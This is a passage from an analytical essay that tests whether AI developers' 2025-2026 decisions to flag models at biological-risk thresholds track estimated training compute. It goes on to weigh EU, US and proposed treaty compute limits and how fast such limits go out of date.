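The comparison between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is the best controlled in the table. Anthropic's system card describes a single mix of training data for both models, with public web pages up to March 2025, and both have the same extended thinking mode. For each model, Anthropic also gave its decision-makers the highest score achieved by any version saved during training. The main known difference is size. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4 (16k thinking)* (2025) describes Opus 4 as Anthropic's largest model in the Claude 4 series, so it probably took more compute to train than Sonnet 4, even if both compute estimates are badly wrong.

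The planning trial adds some detail, because uplift also rose in the order of estimated compute:

| Step | Compute | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4 | × 1.5 | × 1.1 |
| Sonnet 4 to Opus 4 | × 3.0 | × 1.5 |

However, three models would fall in the right order by chance one time in six, and the order does not hold on every test. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4 did worse than 3.7 Sonnet on the Virology Capabilities Test, though Sonnet 4 probably took more compute to train.

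OpenAI flagged GPT-5 but cleared GPT-4.5, which took about 5.4 times as much training compute. The ratio is still 1.7 using the low end of the compute range for GPT-4.5 and the high end for GPT-5.

The two models' different training methods can explain this. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without the reasoning training it gave GPT-5. Epoch AI says that after new reasoning methods arrived around September 2024, tripling the compute for later training was at least as useful as tripling it for pre-training. In its illustrative budget of $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for later training, tripling the later training would cost an extra $4 million, while tripling the pre-training would cost an extra $400 million. A company could therefore make a model much more capable while hardly changing its total compute.

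o3 and ChatGPT agent have different labels but little known difference in compute, and the same is probably true of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think.

One OpenAI pair, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5, does fit the pattern at Anthropic. OpenAI cleared gpt-oss-120b, which it released two days before GPT-5 and trained with only about a seventeenth as much compute. But this pair is less well matched than Anthropic's. OpenAI could hardly have released an open-weight model that it rated High, and the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's question sets. OpenAI also cleared o4-mini, which may be another small model with strong biology scores. Epoch AI thinks it probably took less than 1e25 FLOP to train, and Ho and Berg judged it broadly as capable as Opus 4.

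### Counting pairs across companies

A simple way to combine these comparisons is to pair each flagged model with each cleared one and count how often the flagged model used more training compute. If compute were unrelated to the labels, this would happen in about half the pairs. The cleared models used here are the six for which Epoch AI publishes a compute figure: Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. With Opus 4 and GPT-5 as the flagged models, that makes 12 pairs.

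- With GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25, Opus 4 is ahead of all six. GPT-5 is ahead of four, ties with Sonnet 4 and is behind GPT-4.5. The flagged model has more compute in 10 of the 12 pairs.
- With GPT-4.5 at 2.7e26, Opus 4 is behind it too, which leaves 9 of 12.

The 12 pairs are not independent because they all draw on the same eight models, so a count of nine or ten is weaker evidence than it sounds. A better check is how often flags assigned at random would produce a count at least as high. There are 28 ways to choose two models out of eight. Counting a tie as half a win, 3 of the 28 choices (about 11%) match or exceed the real count if GPT-4.5's training compute is 6.4e25 FLOP, and 5 (about 18%) do if it is 2.7e26 FLOP.

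Half of the pairs compare models from different companies, which may have used different standards, but this makes little difference to the count. The six pairs within a single company give 5 wins with either figure for GPT-4.5, and the other six give 5 or 4, depending on the figure.

The choice of cleared models matters somewhat more. Adding o1, o3 and gpt-oss-120b would raise the count to 15 of 18, using the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5. But the compute figures for o1 and o3 are GPT-4o's figure plus an assumed amount for reinforcement learning, so they add almost no new evidence.

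### How much of the pattern is release date

Both flagged models came out in mid-2025, and half of the cleared ones came out in 2024. Companies were using more compute by 2025, but they also had better training methods and were more worried about biology. Splitting the pairs by the cleared model's release year gives this result:

| Cleared models | Pairs | Wins, GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 | Wins, GPT-4.5 at 2.7e26 |
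|---|---|---|---|
| Released in 2024 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Released in 2025 | 6 | 4, with one tie | 3, with one tie |

Every flagged model has more training compute than every 2024 model in the comparison. When the flagged models are paired with the other 2025 models, using the better estimate for GPT-4.5, they have more compute in only half the pairs. If two of the five 2025 models were flagged at random, the flagged models would have more compute in at least that many pairs half the time.

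Another weakness of the 2024 pairs is that Epoch AI estimated the compute of all three 2024 models from benchmark scores, so the figures partly reflect the models' ability. Dropping these pairs for that reason leaves the same six 2025 pairs.

However, every loss in the 2025 group involves GPT-4.5, which was released in 2025 but belongs with the 2024 models by its methods. Epoch AI thinks its training run probably ended in September 2024, and *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* gives its knowledge cutoff as October 2023. Moving it to the older group leaves four 2025 pairs, with three wins and one tie, and brings the older group down to six wins out of eight. The result of the split by year therefore depends on a single model and does not show that compute stops mattering among recent models.

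Release date predicts the labels better than training compute does when scored the same way. Opus 4 came out later than five of the six cleared models and on the same day as the sixth, Sonnet 4, and GPT-5 came out later than all six. The flagged model is therefore newer in 11 of the 12 pairs and tied in the other.

Training compute was rising when companies began to flag models in mid-2025, so the flagged models would tend to have more compute than those of the year before, whatever the reason for the flags. Epoch AI counts Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above 1e26 FLOP, and expects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 if trends continue.

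Only comparisons between models released at about the same time can separate the effect of training compute from that of release date. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 came out on the same day, and gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 came out within the same week. In both cases the company flagged the model with more compute. These two pairs are better evidence for an effect of compute than the other comparisons combined, although each decision was made by a single company that knew which model was larger.

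### Moving the estimates to the ends of their ranges

The pair count treats uncertain estimates as exact. The next table shows the count when one estimate at a time moves to each end of its range. The starting count is 9 out of 12, with GPT-4.5 at 2.7e26. Ties do not count as wins.

| Estimate moved | Wins at the low end | Wins at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 |
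| Claude 3 Opus | 9 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 9 | 9 |

GPT-5 affects the count most, because its central compute estimate is only slightly above those of three cleared models and level with Sonnet 4's. If OpenAI used little reinforcement learning, GPT-5 took about 3.3e25 FLOP, which is more than only Claude 3 Opus. The count then falls to 6 out of 12, the number expected by chance.

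Varying all the compute estimates at once gives a much wider spread. With the flagged models at the bottom of their ranges and the cleared models at the top, the flagged model has the higher training compute in 2 of the 12 pairs. With the opposite settings, it has the higher compute in 11.

That test is too harsh in some respects because several of the errors would be correlated. Epoch AI derived its range for Opus 4 from its range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so if one is too high, the other probably is too, and the order stays the same. If OpenAI built GPT-5 on the pre-trained model behind GPT-4o, GPT-5 cannot have taken less compute than GPT-4o, whatever the true figure is.

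Some conclusions hold anywhere within the ranges:

- Opus 4 took more compute than Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at least as much as GPT-4o.
- GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5.

Opus 4 probably also took more training compute than Sonnet 4 because it is the larger model, though their compute ranges overlap. It is almost as likely that Opus 4 took more than 3.7 Sonnet, since Anthropic said its next models would be much bigger. The other comparisons are uncertain, including whether Opus 4 took more compute than GPT-4.5 and where GPT-5 ranks among the cleared Claude models.

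The firm conclusions conflict on whether the threshold decisions are linked to training compute. Those that support a link compare Opus 4 with models about a year older, while the one that compares two models released in 2025 is evidence against it.

Even these conclusions depend on fairly narrow ranges for the compute estimates. Epoch AI gives speculative estimates a 90% interval of a factor of 31 either way. If that interval applied to Opus 4, it would be unclear which model used more compute in any of the six pairs that include Opus 4.

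### The case for a compute threshold

A defender of the compute threshold would start by setting GPT-4.5 aside, because it is not a reasoning model. Reasoning training changes how much ability a company gets from a given amount of compute, so it makes sense to compare reasoning models only with each other. In order of estimated compute, they are:

| Cleared | Flagged |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, 3e24 | GPT-5, 5e25 |
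| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.4e25 | ChatGPT agent, about 5e25 |
| o1, 3.9e25 | Claude Opus 4, 1.5e26 |
| o3, 4.4e25 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 5.0e25 | |

In 13 of the table's 15 pairings of a flagged model with a cleared one, the flagged model has more training compute, and the other 2 are ties. The two pairs of models released together fit this pattern, as does the order of uplift in Anthropic's planning trial. A plausible explanation is that models trained with more compute tend to be better at most things, which makes them harder to clear.

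On this view, GPT-4.5 was an exception because OpenAI changed its training method. If GPT-4.5 had received GPT-5's reasoning training, it might well have been flagged, and the order at OpenAI would then have matched the order at Anthropic.

However, the evidence for a clear division among reasoning models is weaker than it looks. The central estimates for o3 and GPT-5 differ by 14%, while the range for each spans a factor of nearly three or more. The agent's estimate is higher than o3's only because it assumes that OpenAI added reinforcement learning to the same base model, which guarantees that order. Without the OpenAI models, the comparison includes only Opus 4 and two smaller Claude models.

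### The case against

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with several times GPT-5's compute but judged it to be below the biological-risk threshold. If a certain amount of compute were enough to bring a model to that threshold, GPT-4.5 should have reached it before GPT-5. GPT-4.5 probably didn't reach it because it lacked reasoning training, but that means the amount of compute needed depends on the training method. A compute threshold in FLOP would then apply only to models trained in roughly the same way at roughly the same time.

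The history of the leading models suggests that this is not a single exception. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, although the compute of the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. Over much of the same period, models went from below expert level to well above it on most public biology tests. A less than threefold increase in compute is unlikely to explain most of that improvement, so better data, reasoning training, tools and longer thinking must have contributed a great deal.

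The labels also changed in OpenAI's and Google's decisions, although compute probably changed little. The companies may simply have been cautious, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may already have been close to the threshold, as its supporters could argue. If so, the labels are weaker evidence for a threshold at any particular amount of compute.

There is a stronger case against than for the idea that a fixed number of FLOP separates dangerous models from safe ones. There is a reasonable case for a narrower claim, that with the same methods at the same time, the model with more compute is more likely to be flagged. Most of the support for this comes from Anthropic's two models of May 2025.

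OpenAI's flagged models used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but that may be temporary. Transformer describes the lull in very large pre-training runs as a pause, and attributes it to a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve performance. If companies apply the newer methods to larger runs, their flagged models will soon use more compute than GPT-4.5. Those models could help test whether compute affects biological results, but they would not settle the question, because they will also be newer and better trained. A more useful test would be for a company to train a large and a small model with the same methods, release them together, and publish the compute and biological results for each.

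## Choosing a compute level from the comparison

A lawmaker who wants to stop models like those flagged in 2025 can't wait for such an experiment and has to choose a compute limit from existing estimates. Compute is an attractive basis for a limit because a developer can calculate the total before training begins. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but they point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

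### Trying 1e25, 5e25 and 1e26

Suppose the rule forbids any training run that reaches a fixed number of FLOP. Three of the four flagged models and nine of the ten cleared ones have compute estimates. The table shows how each limit would have affected these models at their central estimates. The brackets give the lowest and highest possible counts if each estimate can fall anywhere within its range.

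| Limit | Flagged models missed, out of 3 | Cleared models stopped, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1e25 | 0 (always 0) | 8 (7 to 8) |
| 5e25 | 0 (0 to 2) | 2 (1 to 6) |
| 1e26 | 2 (1 to 3) | 1 (1 to 2) |

A limit of 1e25 FLOP is low enough to catch every flagged model, but it also catches every cleared model except gpt-oss-120b. It would have stopped GPT-4, which used about 2.1e25 FLOP, two years before any developer flagged a model.

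A limit of 5e25 FLOP, chosen to fit the data, looks much better. It would have stopped every flagged model, and the only models stopped unnecessarily would have been GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. But the central estimates for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent are both about 5e25, so a limit of 6e25 would have missed both. GPT-5 may have taken as little as 3.3e25, and a limit low enough to be sure of stopping it would also have stopped seven of the nine cleared models.

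A limit of 1e26 would catch only one flagged model, Claude Opus 4, and even that is uncertain because its range starts at 5e25. GPT-5 is below the limit across its whole range. The limit would also catch one cleared model, GPT-4.5, which has a higher estimate than any flagged model. Any limit that caught Opus 4 would therefore also catch GPT-4.5, unless the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 is badly wrong.

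The table omits Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have no training compute estimates. Both would probably exceed the lowest limit, and neither of the two higher limits would be likely to separate them.

It may be reasonable for these limits to stop some of the cleared models. In its biological tests, OpenAI found little difference between o3 and the models it flagged, so a lawmaker might be content to stop o3 as well. That argument favours a lower limit, but it relies on the test results and doesn't depend on o3's training compute.

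### Lines already in law

The European Union's AI Act uses 1e25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks" (Epoch AI, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 1e26 FLOP. Both state laws address catastrophic risks, defined as risks that materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

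These legal thresholds serve a different purpose from the limits in the trial. A developer whose model exceeds one takes on legal duties but may still train and sell the model. The laws also cover dangers other than biology, such as cyberattacks, so lawmakers did not choose the numbers to separate the flagged models from the cleared ones. The European threshold covers all three flagged models that have compute estimates. The American threshold covers Opus 4 but, if the estimates are right, neither GPT-5 nor ChatGPT agent.

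All these laws count only the compute used in training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate the compute models use when answering, found no existing regime that imposes duties based on that compute. Letting a model think longer or make several attempts in parallel therefore doesn't bring it closer to a legal threshold.

### Proposed international limits

Several groups have proposed treaties that would ban training above a certain level of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals, four of which name a compute limit. The four are the proposal by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

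| Proposal | Ban above | Lighter control above | Flagged models the ban would have stopped, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1e24 | 1e22, approval and monitoring | 3 |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 1e25 | none given | 3 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 1e27 | 1e25, licence | 0 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 1e27 | 1e25, licence | 0 |

The bans' compute limits differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because the bans are meant to prevent different things. Aguirre wants to stop the development of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and his limit of 1e27 is about twice the largest known training run of 2025. It would have allowed every model in the comparison, although nearly all would have needed a licence.

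Scher and colleagues also want to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would ban training above 1e24 FLOP, a limit set below the level they expect to be dangerous with current methods, as a margin for improved methods. By their count, 50 to 100 models had exceeded that limit by mid-2025. They put gpt-oss-120b at about 5e24 FLOP, so their treaty would have banned even the smallest cleared model in the comparison.

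Their treaty also has a separate limit of 1e23 FLOP on training that starts from an existing model. They included it because anyone can download open-weight models and improve them. The limit would also restrict the reinforcement learning that turns an ordinary model into a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took about 6e23 FLOP, six times the limit, but added only about a fifth to the model's total training compute. An increase that small is unlikely to push a model over a limit on total compute, even though reasoning training made models much more capable. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capability, but it gives no FLOP figure for them.

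### How fast a level goes out of date

Any fixed level gets weaker over time because developers learn to reach the same ability with less compute. If 5e25 FLOP was enough for a flagged model in August 2025, and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer needs:

5 × 10²⁵ ÷ gᵗ

| Yearly improvement | August 2026 | August 2027 | Drops below 1e25 after |
|---|---|---|---|
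| 2× | 2.5e25 | 1.3e25 | 28 months |
| 3× | 1.7e25 | 5.6e24 | 18 months |
| 6× | 8.3e24 | 1.4e24 | 11 months |
| 9× | 5.6e24 | 6.2e23 | 9 months |

If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 6 each year, a developer could have matched GPT-5 below the European threshold by the summer of 2026. Matching it under the 1e24 ban would take longer, a little over two years at that rate and about three and a half if the yearly factor is 3. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, partly to slow this decline.

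The rates in the table come from published estimates, which vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by many governments, cites a 2024 study that found an improvement of roughly 2× to 6× a year. Anthropic's figure of 2.8×, from a footnote to its 2025 policy, is near the low end of that range.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) arrives at about 6× by putting models' scores on many benchmarks onto one scale of capability. With training compute held fixed, models gained about 0.297 units a year on this scale. Multiplying the compute by e, or about 2.7, added 0.168 units. A year of better methods was therefore worth 0.297 ÷ 0.168 ≈ 1.77 such multiplications:

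e^1.77 ≈ 5.9

Repeating the calculation within three model families gave rates from 1× to 50×. For the most efficient models of their time, the central estimate was about 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×. This higher rate is arguably the relevant one for a limit meant to cover every developer, because the first company to reach a dangerous level of capability with little compute will probably be one of the most efficient.

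Algorithmic progress may not happen at a steady yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares its own experiments with an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7× a year. For models trained with only about 1e16 FLOP, the gain over the decade may have been just 20-fold, or 1.35× a year. At 2023 compute levels, the switch to the Transformer architecture, which language models now use, accounted for 72% of the measured progress on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and amount of data.

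If progress comes mainly from a few large changes, a compute limit could remain adequate for some time and then become inadequate within months. Reasoning training was arguably such a change. Epoch AI's central estimate is that it improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, which equals roughly two years of progress at 3× per year.

These rates are based on text prediction and general benchmarks, not biology. The compute a model needs to help with a biological weapon could fall at a different pace. It might fall faster, since a developer can train specifically on laboratory problems, or more slowly if the useful knowledge is rare and a small model can't retain it. The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b scored about as well as o3 on SecureBio's question sets with only about a fifteenth of the compute. OpenAI released the two models less than four months apart, so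 ordinary progress can't explain a gap that large.

Regulators will be under pressure to raise their limits. Epoch AI's median projection is that more than 200 notable models will have been trained with over 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2030, with 61 in its cautious scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. It concludes that regulators will have to either handle a large number of models or raise the limit. But if they raise it to keep the number manageable, they will miss models that better methods have made just as capable with less compute.

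### What developers have flagged since August 2025

If the level is falling, developers should by now be flagging models trained with less compute than GPT-5 or Opus 4. They have begun to flag smaller models.

| Release | Model | Determination |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | flagged, ASL-3 |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | cleared, ASL-2 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | flagged, ASL-3 |
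| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | below CBRN uplift 1 |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | flagged at CB-1, below CB-2 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | treated as High |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | flagged at CB-1 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | flagged at CB-1, below CB-2 |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | flagged at CB-1, below CB-2 |

CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's current names for its chemical and biological thresholds. CB-1 keeps the central wording of CBRN-3. CB-2 covers helping more capable groups, such as expert teams with moderate resources, work towards weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

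Anthropic sells its models in three sizes, which from largest to smallest are Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and over time it has flagged smaller ones. It cleared Sonnet 4 in May 2025 but could not rule out the threshold for Sonnet 4.5 four months later. It cleared Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 and flagged its successor, Haiku 5.5, a year later. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on four automated tests related to CB-1, but lower than Opus 5.

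This is what we would expect if the compute needed were falling, but it doesn't prove that it is. Anthropic has published no training compute for any of these models, so outsiders can't tell whether Haiku 5.5 took less than the 5e25 estimated for GPT-5. In Epoch AI's median projection, the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year. If the compute for Anthropic's smaller models grew at a similar rate, Haiku 5.5 could have taken more than Sonnet 4 did.

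The system card for Sonnet 4.5 contains one indirect clue about the model's training compute. Anthropic decided that the model was not "notably more capable" than those it had already tested, which under its rules means less than a fourfold increase in Effective Compute. That measure includes better methods as well as FLOP, so it can't be converted into a figure for training compute.

Anthropic may also have become quicker to flag models. It prepared ASL-3 safeguards for Sonnet 4.5 in advance, relied on automated tests, and applied the safeguards because the model did better than Opus 4.1 on many of the tests. It also used only automated tests for Haiku 5.5, because that model was not at the frontier. A planning trial like the one for Opus 4 would have been better evidence. Anthropic writes of Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 for vetted users, that it is difficult to say with full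 confidence whether any model passes CB-1.

The upper threshold is no clearer. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that Opus 4.7 and many other models already give significant help if CB-2 is read literally. It decided that the wording did not match the risk it had in mind and said it would probably revise the wording. Its policy at the time no longer specified which test results would show that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI has not published tests that would show whether a model has reached Critical, its higher level, but it presented its tests of GPT-5.5 as ruling that level out.

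Google's decision on Gemini 3 Pro complicates the comparison because the company judged this newer model to be below the capability level it could not rule out for Deep Think. Google changed the level's wording between the two decisions. The revised level covers actors with low to medium resources and requires additional expected harm "at severe scale", so the decisions don't use quite the same standard.

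For a recent model with published inputs, one has to look outside these companies. Beam, an open-weight model from the developer Reflection, has 23.4 billion active parameters, and *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 23.8 trillion tokens of pre-training data:

6 × (2.34 × 10¹⁰) × (2.38 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Reflection then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, each with a peak speed of about 2.5e15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. If the chips averaged 5 to 20% of that speed, the usual assumption for reinforcement learning, this stage took between 3.2e24 and 1.3e25 FLOP. It would then have matched or exceeded the pre-training, and Beam's total would be between about 6.5e24 and 1.6e25. It is therefore uncertain whether Beam is above the European line, even though more is known about its compute than about that of any flagged model. Reflection rated Beam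 "Limited" for biological weapons despite a very high score on a virology test, so there still appears to be no flagged model with known compute.

### The case for a limit far below the flagged models

Someone who considers the danger severe would set the limit below 5e25 in case the estimates are wrong. Scher and colleagues argue that the limit should be conservative because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and setting it too high could be catastrophic. The trial supports part of this argument. The lowest flagged estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or more, and a year of better methods could lower the level by another factor of three to six. To allow for both, the limit would have to start at about 1e25 and be lower after a year.

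Enforcement is another reason to leave a margin. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says training thresholds work only if advanced models need large clusters that governments can monitor and models below the threshold remain safe. Developers could avoid the need for large clusters by spreading a training run over many small sites, and better methods make models below the threshold more dangerous.

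A lower limit is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take 145 days to perform 5e25 FLOP, and 1,000 H100s could perform 8e24 in about 230 days. If 8e24 FLOP becomes enough for a model like GPT-5, governments would have to search for sites that look like thousands of other buildings, because the cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or hotel. Scher and colleagues would therefore require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 1e24 FLOP.

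A limit of 1e25 also has large drawbacks. It would have stopped eight of the nine cleared models, along with all their legitimate uses, but allowed gpt-oss-120b. It would not affect models people have already downloaded. These drawbacks may be acceptable to someone trying to prevent human extinction, as Scher and colleagues are, but they are much harder to justify with the biological evidence from 2025, which did not establish that even the flagged models could enable a novice to make a weapon.

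### The case for using compute only to trigger testing

The alternative is to keep a low compute threshold but make the consequence of crossing it much milder. The developer would have to test the model for dangerous biological abilities, and what happens next would depend on the results. *Beyond Training* takes a similar position, calling compute thresholds "a useful pre-screen" that can't govern what happens once a model exists.

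A trigger at 1e25 would have required testing for all three flagged models and eight cleared ones. Developers tested all eleven anyway, so the rule would have meant little extra work for these companies. It would have mattered more for Grok 3, which was far above the trigger and has no published determination. Catching a harmless model is also less serious under a testing rule than under a ban, because the developer loses time and money on testing but keeps the model.

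Using a FLOP count only to decide which models to examine first answers much of the usual criticism of compute limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted" because the link between compute and risk is poorly understood and changes quickly. That is a strong objection to using the count to decide whether a model is dangerous, but a weaker one to this use.

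A compute trigger can still miss models that need testing. Following an analysis by Pistillo and Villalobos, *Beyond Training* lists four ways a developer could build a very capable model while staying below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, or spending more compute on each answer. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. A rule could deal with some of these cases by also requiring a new test after major changes to a model. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires one after six months of accumulated improvements.

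The more serious difficulty is deciding what to do with the test results. The developers' tests in 2025 were mostly inconclusive, and a legal duty to run them would not change that. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common minimum threshold for biology from expected harm, which they calculate by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm from each success. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so a model that makes planning much easier may hardly change it if the practical stages remain very difficult. They concluded that there was too little evidence to support a numerical threshold, partly because there have been so few biological attacks. Until someone sets a pass mark, a regulator would have to rely on the developers' judgement or require safeguards whenever a test fails to rule out the danger.

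Testing also comes late, so a finished model can be stolen before anyone has assessed it, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training has a strong incentive to find the model safe. Banning the training run avoids both problems. For the biological risks seen in 2025, though, there is a stronger case for using a compute level to trigger testing, because the compute estimates are good enough to decide which models to test but not which to forbid.

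A regulator would still have to lower the trigger over time. If it divided the trigger by 3 each year, 1e25 in August 2025 would become about 3.3e24 a year later, roughly the compute of gpt-oss-120b or of Beam's pre-training. More than 50 models had passed 1e24 by mid-2025, so the regulator would soon have to deal with far more models than the dozen or so in the comparison. It could probably run only automated tests on most of them, like those Anthropic used for Haiku 5.5, and would keep human trials for the few that scored highest.
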